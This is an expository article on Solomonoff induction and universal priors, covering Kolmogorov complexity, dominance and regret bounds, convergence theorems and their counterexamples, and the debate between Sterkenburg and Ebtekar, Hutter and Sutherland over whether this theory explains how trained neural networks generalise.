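# Optimality theorems for universal priors and how trained models generalise

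## Hypotheses that fit the same data, and the universal prior

A universal prior assigns probabilities to data before any of it is observed. It gives some weight to every pattern that a computer program can generate, and more weight to patterns with short programs. Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, proposed the idea in the 1960s as an answer to the problem of induction, which is how to justify inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Prediction from such a prior is called Solomonoff induction. Theorems show that, in precisely defined senses, it does nearly as well as prediction by any method that a computer could run.

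Researchers disagree on whether the theory of universal priors helps to explain why trained neural networks often do well on new data. A large network can fit its training data in a vast number of ways, most of which would fail on new data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the theory gives little guidance on real learners. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that it supplies the only known answer to a problem that every account of generalisation has to face, which is that data alone never single out a rule.

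### A function seen at three points

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a function whose inputs and possible outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

A function of this kind is a list of 19 outputs. The data fix three of them, and each of the other 16 can take any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Of these, 19¹⁵, or about 15 quintillion, have f(0) = 0. The same number have f(0) = 9, and the same holds for every other value. In general, with n inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data, and at any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each of the k values. This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning methods do equally poorly on average over every possible target.

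The same count can be stated in terms of belief. A prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before the data arrive, and the posterior assigns them afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that hypothesis gave to the data, then rescaling so that the total is one. Here a function either fits the data or does not, so the rule keeps the functions that fit, in their old proportions, and removes those that don't. If the prior was uniform over all 19¹⁹ functions, the remaining functions all have equal weight, and the posterior probability that f(0) = 0 is 19¹⁵/19¹⁶, or 1/19, the same as before the data. The learner has therefore learned nothing about the other sixteen values from the three it now knows.

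Test data do not solve this problem. Suppose a statistician draws a fitting function at random, checks it on three held-out inputs, and keeps drawing until one passes. A draw passes about once in 6,859 tries, and the function that finally passes is still uniformly random on the remaining 13 inputs. Past experience does not help either, because learning how to learn is itself a learning problem. Each solved problem, with its whole function revealed, can be treated as a single data point in a larger problem, and the same counting applies. Ebtekar and colleagues add a version with evolution. Each creature in a population computes one function and dies when it gives the wrong output for the day's input. If the initial population is uniform over all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

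Most people would still guess f₁(x) = x. But f₂(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with every result reduced to its remainder on division by 19, also fits all three observations, and it gives f₂(0) = 9. The family of polynomials up to degree three has 130,321 members. Exactly 19 of them pass through the three points, and they give 19 different answers at 0, so a uniform prior over this family is as uninformative about f(0) as a uniform prior over everything. A smaller family can settle the answer, but the answer depends on the family chosen. Only f₁ fits among the 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀, while only f₂ fits among the 361 polynomials of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Statistical learning theory favours small families because performance on the training data then tends to carry over to fresh data, but it provides no general way to pick the family that contains a good approximation to the truth.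 Choosing polynomials of low degree doesn't guarantee a good approximation either, since they fit the step function 10⌊x/10⌋ badly even though it is easy to describe.

The learner therefore needs an inductive bias, something that makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit its data equally well. Both camps agree on this. For Sterkenburg, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every method carries restrictive assumptions, which suit some circumstances and fail in others. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object to the uniform average itself. They find it absurd to hold, after a long run of black ravens, that the next one is as likely to be white or red as black. Their objection doesn't dispute the counting. It gives a reason to reject uniform weights but doesn't settle which weights should replace them.

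"Uniform" is also ambiguous. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. A uniform prior could give equal weight to each possible number of black draws, or to each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. After ten black balls in a row, the first prior gives probability 11/12 to an eleventh (if all orderings with the same number of black balls are equally likely), while the second still gives 1/2. Over an infinite list of hypotheses, no uniform prior exists, because equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity instead of 1. A prior that gives every computable hypothesis positive weight must therefore weight them unequally.

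### Programs and their lengths

Solomonoff used programs as the hypotheses and their lengths to set the weights. This requires a precise definition of a program, which is based on the machine Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write and where to move next. According to the Church-Turing thesis, such machines can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

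Some Turing machines are universal. Given a coded description of any other machine, followed by that machine's input, a universal machine produces the output which the other machine would have produced. An ordinary computer running a piece of software is the everyday case. The theory fixes one universal machine as the reference machine U, in effect a choice of programming language. A program p is then a string of bits on U's input tape, and its length l(p) is the number of bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

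K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a string of one thousand random digits. A one-line loop prints the first. The shortest program for the second is typically not much shorter than a print command followed by the digits, so the string's complexity is about its length. The exact complexities depend on which machine serves as U.

A preference for short programs has a strong effect because there are few of them. Only 2ⁿ − 1 binary strings are shorter than n bits, so fewer than 2ⁿ objects can have complexity below n. About 2⁶⁸ functions fit the three observations, so at most one in a million of them can have a program shorter than 48 bits. In any ordinary programming language, f₁ has one of the shortest programs ("return the input"), f₂ takes a somewhat longer formula, and a typical fitting function takes a table of its sixteen unseen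 values, which is about 68 bits. A prior that halves the weight for each additional bit gives these functions very different weights, whereas a uniform prior weights them equally.

### Random bits through a universal machine

Complexity is defined for single objects, but a predictor needs a probability for every possible beginning of a data sequence. Solomonoff obtained such probabilities by feeding a universal machine random input. In *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which grew out of a 1984 workshop, he describes a machine with a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and a work tape. The machine cannot change a bit it has written to the output tape, so further input can only extend the output. Such machines are called monotone. Their programs may run forever, which suits data that keep arriving.

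Now flip a fair coin for each bit of input. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with the string x. To calculate it, list the minimal programs for x, those that make U print x (and perhaps more) but would no longer do so without their last bit. Then

M(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, summed over all minimal programs p for x.

The formula holds because the coin produces a particular program p of length l(p) with probability 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾, and no minimal program is the beginning of another, so these events are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add. Rathmanner and Hutter arrive at the same sum by counting. Among all input strings of some large length L, exactly 2ᴸ⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾ begin with p, so a shorter program accounts for a larger share of them. The outputs are biased even though the inputs are uniform, because many different inputs begin with the same short program.

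A toy machine, far from universal, makes the calculation concrete. Its first input bits select one of four modes. After 0, it copies every later input bit to the output. After 10, it reads two bits and prints them over and over. After 110, it reads three bits and prints those over and over. After 111, it reads three bits, prints them once and falls silent. Suppose the data so far are 010. Each mode has one minimal program that fits:

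| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 010 | 4 | 1/16 | 010, then a copy of further input | 0 or 1, equally likely |
| 10 01 | 4 | 1/16 | 010101… | 1 |
| 110 010 | 6 | 1/64 | 010010… | 0 |
| 111 010 | 6 | 1/64 | 010 | none |

Adding the weights gives M(010) = 10/64. For the longer string 0101, the two-bit loop contributes 4/64 and the copying mode 2/64, so M(0101) = 6/64. For 0100, the three-bit loop contributes 1/64 and the copying mode 2/64, so M(0100) = 3/64. These two add to 9/64, which is 1/64 less than M(010), because one program prints 010 and then stops.

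That shortfall is why M is a semimeasure and not a probability measure. A probability measure's values for x0 and x1 add up to its value for x, but a semimeasure only has to satisfy M(x0) + M(x1) ≤ M(x), with a value of at most one for the empty string. Solomonoff's prediction rule divides out the loss by setting the probability that the next bit is 1 to M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), which is 6/9, or two thirds, in the toy case. If the next bit is 1, the three-bit loop is ruled out, and the probability that a 0 follows is 5/6. If that 0 comes, the probability of another 1 is 9/10. The copying mode alone would have kept every prediction at one half. It is the uniform prior over sequences, included in the machine as one hypothesis among several, and its relative weight falls as a program with a real regularity keeps fitting the data.

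The real M replaces these four modes with every program for a universal machine. Nobody can compute its values exactly, but running more and more programs for longer and longer gives estimates that approach them from below. Learning a function can also be treated as sequence prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter write the inputs and outputs in one line, so the earlier example becomes 4, 4, 8, 8, 11, 11, 0, and the task is to predict the next number.

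Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed four models of induction, one of them equivalent to a Bayesian method with prior probabilities based on the lengths of inputs to a universal Turing machine. According to its abstract, the paper contains few rigorous results. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi describes the notion of complexity as a side product of Solomonoff's approach to induction. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached the same notion independently.

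Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the rigorous framework in his 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*. It defines semi-computable measures as the output distributions of algorithmic processes on random input, and proves that one of them is universal, meaning that it is at least as large as any other up to a constant factor. Levin read this measure as a "prior probability". If one knows nothing about a sequence, the weakest claim one can make is that the universal measure could have generated it. He also showed that the probability of a first 1 after n zeros is typically around 1/n. He warns against applying this directly to the sunrise, because after 10,000 years of sunrises the chance of none tomorrow would be about one in 3,650,000 only if that record were all anyone knew about the Sun.

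Other names for M include algorithmic probability, the Solomonoff prior and the Solomonoff-Levin prior. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, introduces it first by its universality and then by tossing a fair coin. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that any such prior can also arise from a different source of random input, such as a biased coin, through a suitably chosen universal machine. With a biased coin, programs of equal length no longer have equal probability, so the link between a program's length and its weight depends on how M is defined. Sterkenburg sees this as a reason for caution about reading M as a vindication of Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations.

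### What training does, and two separate questions

A neural network is a formula that turns an input into an output and has many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights, and an algorithm then changes them in small steps until the loss is low. The loss measures how far the network's outputs on the training data are from the correct ones. In a large network, many different settings of the weights achieve a low loss, and they can give different outputs for inputs outside the training data. A flexible enough network trained on the three observations above could learn f₁, f₂, or a function nobody would think to write down.

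A network's flexibility doesn't explain which function it learns among those that fit the data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that people often credit the success of networks to universal approximation theorems, which show that networks can approximate arbitrary functions. Histograms have an equivalent property. The counting argument is strongest for a class that can represent every function on 19 inputs.

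Which prior predicts well is a separate question from which hypothesis a given learner adopts, and much of the dispute is about how the two relate. Theorems about M address the first question by comparing the losses of different predictors on the same data. For a network, the answer to the second depends on its architecture, initial weights and training algorithm, so researchers have to find it by proving results about networks or experimenting on them. Even if someone proved that betting on f₁ is wise, a particular network might still settle on f₂. If experiments showed networks repeatedly settling on f₁, that would reveal a bias in the networks, but whether the bias helped them predict well would still depend on where the data came from.

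Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a system that generalises across nearly arbitrary tasks needs something approaching a universal bias, and they cite early evidence that modern networks lean towards short descriptions. They say it remains to be seen whether this bias extends to short programs in general, and what practical training methods do with it. Sterkenburg accepts that a network can have a measurable bias towards functions that some compression algorithm describes briefly, and he finds this interesting. But every learner that can be run has a restrictive bias, and Sterkenburg would have researchers ask which data suit that bias. He thinks the label "universal" is of little use in answering that question.

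## The proved results on dominance, regret and convergence

The main theorems about the universal prior M rest on a single inequality. It holds for any weighted average of predictors, even one defined without reference to computation, so the proof below covers the general case first and then applies it to M.

### Mixtures and dominance

Take a countable list of predictors ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on. Each one assigns a probability νᵢ(x) to every finite string x, and therefore a probability to each possible next symbol. Give every predictor a positive weight wᵢ, so that the weights add up to at most one. The mixture predictor ξ then assigns to x the weighted average

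ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

To predict the next symbol, ξ averages the members' predictions, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards members that have predicted well.

Log loss measures how well a predictor does. It is minus the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/8 costs three bits, and certainty in the right symbol costs nothing. Since the probability of a string is the product of its successive next-symbol probabilities, the losses along the string add up to −log₂ ν(x). The regret of ξ against νᵢ is the difference between their total losses, and three lines suffice to bound it:

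1. ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ νᵢ(x), because no other term of the sum is negative.
2. −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ), by taking logarithms and changing signs.
3. The regret of ξ against νᵢ is therefore at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits, on every string x.

The first line is dominance, which means that the mixture gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any member gives it.

In the toy machine with four modes, the program that repeats 01 forever has weight 1/16. If the data are 010101…, that program loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits in total. The mixture gives the correct next bit probability 1/2, 1/2, 5/8, 2/3, 5/6, 9/10 and so on, and its total loss approaches 3.85 bits. The total is slightly below 4 because Solomonoff's rule divides out the probability of programs that stop, which can only raise the probability of the correct bit. The copying mode alone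 loses one bit per symbol, or 1,000 bits after 1,000 symbols.

A constant bound on regret is a strong guarantee. *Universal Prediction*, Sterkenburg's (2018) doctoral thesis on Solomonoff's theory, compares it with weaker ones. If regret may grow in proportion to the length n of the data, the mixture can keep losing the same extra amount at every step. If regret grows like √n, the extra loss per step shrinks like 1/√n, and if it grows like log n, the extra loss shrinks like 1/n. With a constant bound of c bits, the average extra loss per symbol is at most c/n.

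The list has to be countable because uncountably many positive weights cannot have a finite sum. A mixture that spreads its weight evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives n ones in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). Its regret against the coin that always lands on 1 is log₂(n + 1), which grows without limit because no single bias has positive weight. The biases that a program can compute are countable, so each can have a positive weight.

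M is also a mixture. The first random bits on U's input tape encode a machine, which then runs on the bits that follow. A code of length l comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so M averages the output distributions of all monotone machines with these weights. These distributions are exactly the semicomputable semimeasures, meaning those that a program can approximate from below, and they include every computable probability measure. Young (2026) concludes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that if a prefix p makes U imitate another machine, the log-loss regret of M against that machine is at most the length of p, and the shortest such p has length K. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) state the general inequality in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* as M(x) ≥ w ν(x), where w equals 2^(−K(ν)) up to a factor that does not depend on ν. The regret of M against any semicomputable ν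 is therefore at most K(ν) bits plus a constant.

Giving every string some positive probability is not enough for dominance. Young's counterexample is a machine that only copies its input. It gives a string of n zeros probability 2⁻ⁿ, while a machine that prints only zeros gives it probability one. As n grows, the first probability falls below any fixed positive fraction of the second, and the copying machine's regret relative to the other machine grows by one bit per symbol.

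### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound compares losses without reference to a true distribution. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that if a computable probability measure μ generates the data, the distance between M's predictions and the true probabilities is bounded. This result follows from dominance in three steps.

Let pₜ be the true probability that the bit at step t is 1, given the bits before it, and let qₜ be M's probability for the same event. Dominance gives ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ ln(1/w) for every string x, so the average of this log ratio over strings generated by μ is also at most ln(1/w).

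Next, split that average into steps. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the average of ln(μ(x)/M(x)) equals the sum over t of the expected value of

dₜ = pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ) + (1 − pₜ) ln((1 − pₜ)/(1 − qₜ)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected extra loss at a single step from using q when p is true. (M's probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. That only increases the extra loss, so the argument still holds.)

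The last step turns divergence into squared error, using the inequality dₜ ≥ 2(pₜ − qₜ)². For fixed p, the difference between the two sides is zero at q = p, and its slope in q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore cannot fall as q moves away from p in either direction, so it is never below zero.

Together the steps give

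Σ E[(pₜ − qₜ)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w) = (ln 2 / 2) K(μ),

where E is the average under μ and the sum runs over all steps, without end. The equality is exact if M is the mixture with weights 2^(−K(ν)). For M defined by random input, the bound carries an additional constant that depends on U.

If the shortest program for μ has 100 bits (about twelve characters of plain text), the bound on the total squared error is 0.3466 × 100, or about 35, however many symbols are predicted. For a 10,000-bit program, the bound is about 3,466. In the toy case, where the true source prints 010101… and has weight 1/16, the bound is ½ ln 16, or 1.39, and the squared errors add up to 0.79. The theorem limits only the total, so it doesn't determine when the errors occur.

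Rare runs could have an enormous total error even if the average is small. Hutter and Muchnik bound the probability of such runs with a sharper result. They measure error by the Hellinger distance hₜ, the sum over outcomes of (√p − √q)², and prove that the total of the hₜ exceeds ln(1/w) + c with probability at most e^(−c/2). For K = 100, ln(1/w) is about 69, and the chance of a total above 89 is at most one in 22,000.

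The proof takes the geometric mean √(pq) of the two predictors at each step and rescales it into a probability by dividing by a factor of at most e^(−hₜ/2). The product of the rescaled probabilities along a string x is at least μ(x) √w times e to the power of half the summed distances. These products add up to one over all strings of a given length, so the average, under μ, of e to the power of half the total distance is at most 1/√w. The probability bound follows because a positive quantity can rarely be much larger than its average.

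Convergence follows because a sum of squares with a finite average is finite with probability one, so its terms go to zero. For any computable μ, M's next-symbol probabilities therefore converge to the true ones with μ-probability one.

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) distinguishes several notions of convergence, including convergence in difference and in ratio. With probability one, the ratio of M's probability to the true one also tends to 1, but only for the symbols that occur. For other symbols the ratio can grow without limit. Hutter and Muchnik give the example of a source in which the chance of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n³). With probability 0.45, this source produces only zeros. On that sequence, M's probability of a 1 falls no faster than about 1/n², so M overestimates the chance by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n. The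 difference still tends to zero, but M's estimate would badly mislead someone who needs to know how rare a rare event is.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two ways a predictor can be universal. A predictor is universally reliable if, for every computable source, its predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one. It is universally optimal if its regret against every computable predictor stays below a constant on every sequence. M has both properties, but they rest on different assumptions.

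| Result | Assumption about the data | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | None; an adversary may choose the string | M's total log loss exceeds that of ν by at most K(ν) bits plus a constant |
| Solomonoff's error bound | A computable μ generates the data | The expected total squared error is at most (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) plus a constant |
| Convergence | A computable μ generates the data | M's predictions approach those of μ with μ-probability one |

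None of these results requires independent, identically distributed data, which much of statistical learning theory assumes. Each symbol may depend on the entire past, and the source may change its behaviour over time, provided that some program describes how it changes. The source may also be deterministic. For a computable sequence such as the digits of π, μ gives that sequence probability one, and M's predictions must converge on it. No one needs to know μ or K(μ) in advance. The constant regret bound does depend on log loss. Sterkenburg notes that for other loss functions the mixture needs a different rule for updating its weights, and that for some of them no constant bound exists.

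Reliability requires assuming that a computable process generates the data, and Sterkenburg finds this claim about the world hard to evaluate. Optimality instead restricts the methods to computable ones. As the statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985, any method that a statistician can carry out must be computable, but nature is not known to have this limit. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had tried to defend induction in a similar way. He argued that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but that one may be able to prove that it succeeds whenever any method does.

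An example from Sterkenburg's thesis shows the advantage of this shift. Consider a mixture over coins of different fixed biases, and data in which each symbol depends on the one before. No coin generates such data, so a theorem that assumes the true source is in the mixture does not apply. But a coin that matches the long-run frequency of ones may predict fairly well, and the mixture's regret against that coin is still bounded. The drawback is that optimality is only relative. If all computable predictors do badly on a given sequence, M may do badly on it too. M is also not computable, so it is not one of the usable methods for which it sets the standard.

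Optimality is mathematically more basic than convergence. Solomonoff's theorem came from taking μ as the competing predictor and averaging the regret. Proving convergence alone requires even less. Sterkenburg derives it from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires only that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. That proof does not use the size of any weight and gives no rate of convergence.

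### Sequences on which convergence fails

Convergence with probability one allows exceptions. A fair coin could land on 1 forever, and M would then come to predict 1 with near certainty while the true probability stayed at one half. This failure is harmless because the sequence does not look like fair coin flips, and one might hope that all the exceptions are of this kind.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random with respect to μ if some constant c satisfies M(x) ≤ c μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence. This means that no regularity in the sequence lets M outperform μ by more than a fixed factor. Such sequences pass every effective statistical test, and together they have μ-probability one. Hutter and Muchnik construct a universal prior M that fails to converge to μ on at least one of them, even though M itself appears in the definition. They also report that a standard textbook contained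 an erroneous proof that M converges on all of them.

The construction starts from any universal prior M and builds a sequence α bit by bit. Step n appends a 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a 1 otherwise. M cannot give both continuations more than 2⁻ⁿ, so it gives every initial segment of α at most the probability that a fair coin does. α is therefore random with respect to the fair coin.

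They then define a semimeasure ν that spreads the fair coin's probability over the strings that come before α in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1. A program can approximate ν from below, because the estimates of α improve in one direction only. Wherever α has a 0, the strings that match α up to that place but have a 1 there come after α and have probability zero under ν, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty.

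Finally, they mix the two, with weight 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M. The mixture dominates everything that M dominates, so it is a universal prior. But at a fixed share of the steps along α, however long the sequence runs, it assigns probability at least 2/3 to a bit whose true probability is 1/2. Its regret against the fair coin stays bounded because its losses at other steps offset its gains at these. A predictor can therefore have low regret on a single sequence even though its predictions don't converge to the true probabilities.

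Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal prior fails to converge on some random sequence. They built a semicomputable predictor whose predictions converge to those of μ on every μ-random sequence, for every computable measure μ, but it does not dominate all semicomputable semimeasures.

Sterkenburg uses their construction to prove that universal predictors need not agree in the limit. For every reference machine, there is a second machine and a sequence on which the two machines' predictions do not converge to each other. Their total log losses on that sequence differ by at most a constant, because each prior dominates the other. When a computable measure μ generates the data, both machines' predictions converge to those of μ with probability one, so the set of sequences on which they keep disagreeing has probability zero under every computable measure.

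### Whether simplicity adds anything

Advocates of Solomonoff induction often present these theorems as support for Occam's razor. M gives more weight to shorter programs and provably predicts well, so a preference for simplicity seems to lead to good prediction. Sterkenburg objects that the proofs rely only on dominance, and that dominance does not require a preference for short programs.

Any positive weights give a regret bound. If a predictor has a 100-bit code, raising its weight to 1/2 and halving all the other weights lowers the bound on regret against it from 100 bits to one and raises every other bound by one bit. The new mixture is as reliable and optimal as the old one in the senses defined above. The same method could produce a universal prior that strongly prefers the contrived cubic polynomial f₂ to the identity function f₁, and every theorem in this section would still apply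 to it.

The earlier result that a biased coin can also generate M is part of the representation theorem, which builds on work by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. According to the theorem, three constructions yield exactly the same class of priors:

- feed fair coin flips to a universal machine;
- feed a universal machine random bits from another computable source, such as a biased coin, as long as no single infinite sequence has positive probability;
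- average all semicomputable semimeasures with computable positive weights.

Part of the proof is easy. A universal machine first reads the code of another machine, so its output distribution is a weighted average over such machines, whatever the source of the input bits. Program length determines the weights only in the first construction. Young extends the equivalence by showing that an average over all universal priors is also a universal prior.

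Some semimeasures dominate every semicomputable semimeasure without being universal in the strict sense. Young gives the example of a machine that always begins by printing a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. It cannot simulate a machine that prints nothing, so it is not strictly universal, but it has the same guarantees. Sterkenburg concludes from such semimeasures that the simplicity bias of Solomonoff's predictors is not even necessary for reliability.

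He also restates the argument for Occam's razor without the word "simplicity". The representation theorem shows that predictors with the simplicity bias are mixtures over all semicomputable sources, and using a Bayesian mixture over a class of sources amounts to assuming that the true source belongs to that class. Solomonoff's theorem then shows that predictors built on the assumption of an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. In Sterkenburg's words, "we got out what we put in." He grants that every mathematical proof draws out what its premises contain, so a defender could still argue that the assumption amounts to a natural notion of simplicity, but would need an argument beyond the theorem to do so.

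The defenders reply that the weights set the size of the constant. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the bound log(1/wᵢ) depends on the weight, though not on the data. Because the weights add up to at most one, no more than 2ᵏ predictors can have a bound of k bits or less. No prior can therefore have a small constant for every predictor, and its designer has to choose which predictors get one. This choice matters a great deal when data is finite. A bound of a million bits guarantees nothing on a string of a thousand bits, because guessing with a fair coin loses only a thousand.

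How much the weights matter depends on the class. Suppose a mixture over a list of predictors that does not include M gives the i-th predictor weight 2⁻ⁱ. Its bound on regret against the millionth predictor is then a million bits. With weights of 2^(−K(i)), the bound is about 40 bits plus a constant, because a program not much longer than 2 log₂ i bits can output i. Both mixtures are reliable for every source on the list, but only the second has a bound small enough to be useful in practice.

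On the complete list of semicomputable semimeasures, the gap largely closes. M is itself semicomputable, so it is on that list, say at position j. Even a mixture with weights 2⁻ⁱ then dominates M with a factor of 2⁻ʲ, and through M it dominates the millionth predictor with a regret bound of about j + 40 bits. Hutter and Muchnik remark that all universal priors share the same slowly shrinking constants for this reason. As Sterkenburg maintains, a preference for short descriptions need not be built in, but every universal prior still has regret bounds that grow no faster than description length. The fixed term j in these bounds can be very large and depends on the prior.

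Ebtekar and colleagues defend a preference for simplicity only relative to the information already at hand. They want small constants against accessible methods, meaning methods that a short program can produce from that information. A predictor with next year's sporting results in its code would beat any predictor without them, but nobody could have written it, so a large regret against it doesn't matter.

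A stronger regret theorem supports this idea. Let q be the available background information, M^q the universal prior whose programs can read q, and p the code of any other predictor. The theorem bounds the regret of M^q relative to that predictor on data x, up to a constant, by the information in p about x beyond what is in q. This information is defined as the number of bits by which access to p would reduce the loss of M^q on x.

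A universal predictor that can read p can also run it, so its loss is at most a constant more than that of p's own predictor. Giving it access to q as well adds at most another constant to its loss. So p's advantage over M^q is at most a constant more than what M^q would gain by also reading p, and that gain is the information just defined.

The theorem improves on the program-length bound when a predictor's code is long for reasons unrelated to the data. If the code includes an endless table of random digits, its complexity is infinite and the program-length bound is useless. But the digits hold almost no information about the data, so the regret of M^q is small. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data, even with random bits. A predictor that beats M^q by 1,000 bits must therefore have started with roughly 1,000 bits of information about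 the data in its code.

They conclude only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict accurately. This does not answer Sterkenburg's question about Occam's razor, since a small regret against short programs gives no reason to think that short programs are more often true. It does give a reason to care about the weights, which dominance alone leaves open. Sterkenburg suspects that any argument for one universal prior over the others is an argument for a particular inductive bias, and would need the same kind of defence as any other bias.

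## What a bound on total error says about one disputed prediction

The theorems about M limit a predictor's total loss over a whole sequence. Often, though, people need to predict a single case, and two rules that fit all the data so far disagree about it. The bounds hold whichever rule is true, and they allow the predictor to be wrong about that case.

### Two programs that disagree after 1,000 observations

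Suppose two deterministic programs, A and B, are 20 and 25 bits long. Both predict the first 1,000 observations correctly, but they disagree about observation 1,001. A mixture that halves a program's weight for each extra bit gives A a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰ and B a starting weight of 2⁻²⁵, so the odds are 32 to 1 in A's favour.

Both programs gave every shared observation probability one, so these observations can't change the odds, which would still be 32 to 1 after a million of them. More data may rule out other programs, but only a case where A and B make different predictions can change the odds between them.

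This example assumes for simplicity that every other program has failed by observation 1,000. The mixture then gives A's prediction a probability of 32/33, about 97%, and B's prediction 1/33, about 3%. If B is right, the mixture loses log₂ 33, or 5.04 bits, on that observation. It then drops A and makes no further errors. The regret bound for B is 25 bits in total.

| | If A is true | If B is true |
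|---|---|---|
| Mixture's probability for the true observation 1,001 | 97% | 3% |
| Loss on the first 1,000 observations | 19.96 bits | 19.96 bits |
| Loss on observation 1,001 | 0.04 bits | 5.04 bits |
| Total loss | 20 bits | 25 bits |
| Regret bound | 20 bits | 25 bits |

The 19.96 bits come from eliminating everything except A and B. These two began with a combined weight of 33/2²⁵, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that weight is 19.96.

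The bound holds in both columns, so it gives no reason to favour either. A different reference machine could swap the two weights, so that the mixture gave B 97%, and the bound would still hold. If B is true and every rival eventually fails, the losses add up to 25 bits regardless of the order in which the rivals fail.

The mixture favours A, but this preference comes from the prior. It is a good preference only if the shorter rule is right often enough in disputes of this kind. A predictor that gave both rules even odds would lose one bit each time. Over many separate problems, giving the shorter rule 97% does better than even odds only if that rule is right more than about 81% of the time, and the regret theorem doesn't establish how often it is right.

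Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, note that the expected future loss of any mixture, relative to the true source, is at most the logarithm of one over that source's current weight. Here the bound is 0.04 bits if A is true and 5.04 bits if B is true, and both figures are exact. But we can't tell which figure applies without already knowing which program is true.

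They also warn that a learner which follows only its best hypothesis can have exponentially worse bounds than a mixture. Each time the mixture gives the true outcome less than half the probability, programs with more than half of the surviving weight are eliminated, so if B is true this happens at most 25 times. A learner that always follows the shortest surviving program may eliminate only one program per error. As many as 2²⁵ programs, about 33 million, could have 25 bits or fewer, and the learner might have to eliminate nearly all of them before reaching B. The bound on total error therefore depends on averaging over programs, and a learner that ends up with one rule, as a trained network does, doesn't get that bound just by preferring short programs.

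### Rules that depart at a chosen moment

B might follow A for 1,000 observations and then predict the opposite. Every rule has rivals like this, one for each point at which a rival could depart from the rule, and no amount of past data can rule out the rivals that depart later. These rivals differ in how many bits a program needs to encode the point of departure.

A simple code for the date starts with one bit, which is 0 if the date itself follows and 1 if the date is a power of ten and only its exponent follows. The date or exponent is written in binary, with one bit after each digit to show whether there is another, so a number with b binary digits takes 2b bits. This count omits the instruction to switch, which has the same length for every date. Since 1,000 is 10³ and 3 has two binary digits, the date 1,000 takes 1 + 4 = 5 bits, so A with this exception is exactly as long as B.

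| Date of departure | Cost of the date | Odds in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 bits | 32 to 1 |
| 1,013 | 21 bits | about 2 million to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 bits | 128 to 1 |
| 982,093 | 41 bits | about 2 trillion to 1 |

After 1,000 observations, the exceptions that start at 1,000 or at a later power of ten together have 3/32 of A's weight. The exceptions that start at any other later date together have about 1/4,000 of it.

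A better code would change the figures but not the pattern. The complexity K(n) of a whole number n is at most about 2 log₂ n, and for most n it is at least log₂ n. An arbitrary date near a million therefore takes roughly 20 to 40 bits to specify, while a few special dates take far fewer.

M behaves in the same way. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n ones in a row, its probability for a 0 is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. M therefore assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. They admit that this may seem absurd, but think some caution about simple numbers is reasonable because structured processes are common in nature and technology. The probability is also tiny in both cases. Someone who has lost count of the observations would average over many values of n, which smooths out the peaks.

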